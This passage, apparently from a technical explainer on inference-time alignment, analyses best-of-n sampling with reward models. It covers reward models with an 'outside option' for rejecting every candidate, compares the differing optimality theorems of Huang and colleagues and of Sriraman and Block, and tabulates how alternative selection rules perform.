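All the rules so far return an answer, even if every candidate is bad. A Bradley–Terry reward model's scores don't show this, because the model is trained only on differences between scores, and the best of 64 unacceptable answers may score well above the rest.

A 2025 design, the reward model with an outside option, gives scores a fixed reference point. Annotators say which of two answers is better and also whether an answer is good enough to use. Training treats "none of these" as an extra option with a score of zero, so an answer that also scores zero has a 50% chance of being acceptable.

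If no candidate scores above zero, or above a stricter limit, the program can sample again, decline to answer or pass the question to a person.

Even when the reward model can reject every candidate, a larger n raises the risk of accepting an unacceptable answer. Suppose the model wrongly accepts 1% of unacceptable answers. If all the candidates are unacceptable, the chance of accepting at least one is 15% with 16 samples and 47% with 64. To keep the overall risk at 1% with 64 samples, the model could wrongly accept only about one unacceptable answer in 6,400. The score limit for accepting an answer therefore has to rise with n, and setting it requires accurate scores in the upper tail, where errors are hardest to measure. The developer also has to collect a second kind of label and accept that some questions will get no answer.

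### Is best-of-n a poor method?

Two theoretical papers reach different conclusions about whether best-of-n is optimal, but their theorems are compatible because they measure the reward model's error and the success of selection differently. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n is suboptimal, meaning that another method has a better worst-case guarantee. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that it is optimal, apart from a logarithmic factor, if the developer chooses n well.

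Huang and colleagues measure the reward model's error, ε², as the average squared difference between score and true quality over ordinary answers, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. A method's loss is how far its expected true quality falls below that of an ideal model. The loss depends on the reward model's error and on how rarely ordinary sampling produces the ideal model's answers, which they express as a number C. If answers are either right or wrong and the ideal model returns a random correct one, C is 1 divided by the share of correct answers.

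They prove that no method can guarantee a loss much below ε√C. For best-of-n, leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantee is

loss ≤ C/n + ε√n

The first term falls with n because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second rises with n because the reward model's errors may all be in the part of the distribution that best-of-n searches. If ε² is 0.0001, for example, the reward model could score 1% of answers too high by 0.1 and the rest correctly, which matters at n = 100. It could instead score one answer in 2,500 too high by 0.5 and the rest correctly.

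The sum is smallest when n is roughly proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), and the loss is then proportional to ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-n cannot do better at any n. InferenceTimePessimism achieves a loss proportional to ε. Reducing ε tenfold therefore improves its guarantee tenfold, but improves the best-of-n guarantee less than fivefold. For a fixed β, the InferenceTimePessimism guarantee also holds for every sufficiently large n, so the developer can tune β and sample as much as the budget allows.

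Best-of-n loses this disadvantage when answers are simply right or wrong. It then matches the best possible guarantee, apart from a logarithmic factor, if n is about C × log(1/ε). With 10% of answers correct and ε = 0.01, that is about 46 samples, again ignoring constants. Huang and colleagues think this explains why the differences in their experiments were often small, since all their main tasks have right and wrong answers. Sriraman and Block add that in those experiments best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better than the new method or needed fewer samples.

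Sriraman and Block measure the reward model's error by how often it puts two ordinary answers in the wrong order. If the model's ranking is a tie and the true ranking isn't, or the reverse, that counts as half an error. They measure success by win rate, the chance that the chosen answer is better than an ordinary one. They argue that these measures suit best-of-n better because developers train reward models on comparisons, and because multiplying all the scores by ten changes the squared error but not which answer is chosen.

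If δ is the share of misordered pairs, their guarantee for best-of-n is roughly

loss ≤ n × δ × log(1/δ) + the ideal answers out of reach

The last term is the part of the ideal model's output that would require making some answers more than about n / log(1/δ) times as likely as in ordinary sampling. The paper then proves that no method can guarantee much less. Overoptimisation is still possible, because the first term grows with n.

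The two conclusions differ because of rare answers that are far better or worse than the rest. The hard cases for best-of-n in Huang and colleagues' proof consist of such answers. They can change average quality a great deal but hardly affect the win rate, which counts a narrow win the same as an overwhelming one. Someone who wants readers to prefer the new answers most of the time can rely on Sriraman and Block's conclusion. If one disastrous answer would outweigh many small improvements, expected quality is the better measure, and the case against best-of-n still applies.

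The theorems also imply different choices of n. According to Sriraman and Block, n should be just large enough to reach the good answers, which is about 10 × log(1/δ) if one answer in ten is good. Further samples add risk in proportion to n. In Huang and colleagues' general case, the best n depends much more on the reward model's accuracy and grows about 4.6-fold when ε falls tenfold.

A developer cannot use either formula to determine whether 16 samples are safe. C and the reward model's error are usually unknown, and the guarantees are weak for realistic errors. For a reward model that orders 94% of pairs correctly, n × δ × log(1/δ) already exceeds 1, the largest possible loss in win rate, at n = 6. If ε² is 0.1, Huang and colleagues' second term reaches 1 at n = 10. The theorems describe how the best n changes as reward models become very accurate, but a developer still has to find the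 best n by testing on marked answers.

Sriraman and Block also propose a method whose guarantee does not get worse as n grows. It ranks all n answers by score and returns a random one from the top 1/M, so no answer can become more than about M times as likely as it was before selection. The method is easier to run than InferenceTimePessimism, which they prove can be worse by any factor on win rate. But M needs tuning just as n does, and they expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice when a developer can control n.

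The next table compares the rules at their best settings, using the earlier example with an overrated top 2%. All figures except those for best-of-n assume unlimited samples and weights based on rank.

| Rule | Best setting | Chance of picking an overrated answer | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n = 6 | 11% | 0.66 |
| Exponential weights (soft best-of-n) | λ = 7 | 13% | 0.65 |
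| Linear weights (as in InferenceTimePessimism) | zero below the top 37% | 11% | 0.68 |
| Random pick from the top 1/M | top 22% | 9% | 0.69 |

The differences are small compared with the loss from a bad setting. A random pick from the top 2% has an expected quality of only 0.20, while best-of-50 still achieves 0.41. The ranking of the rules also depends on the fault in the reward model. If the calibration curve kept rising to the top, a random pick from the top 22% would have an expected quality of 0.745, and best-of-n would overtake it at nine samples.
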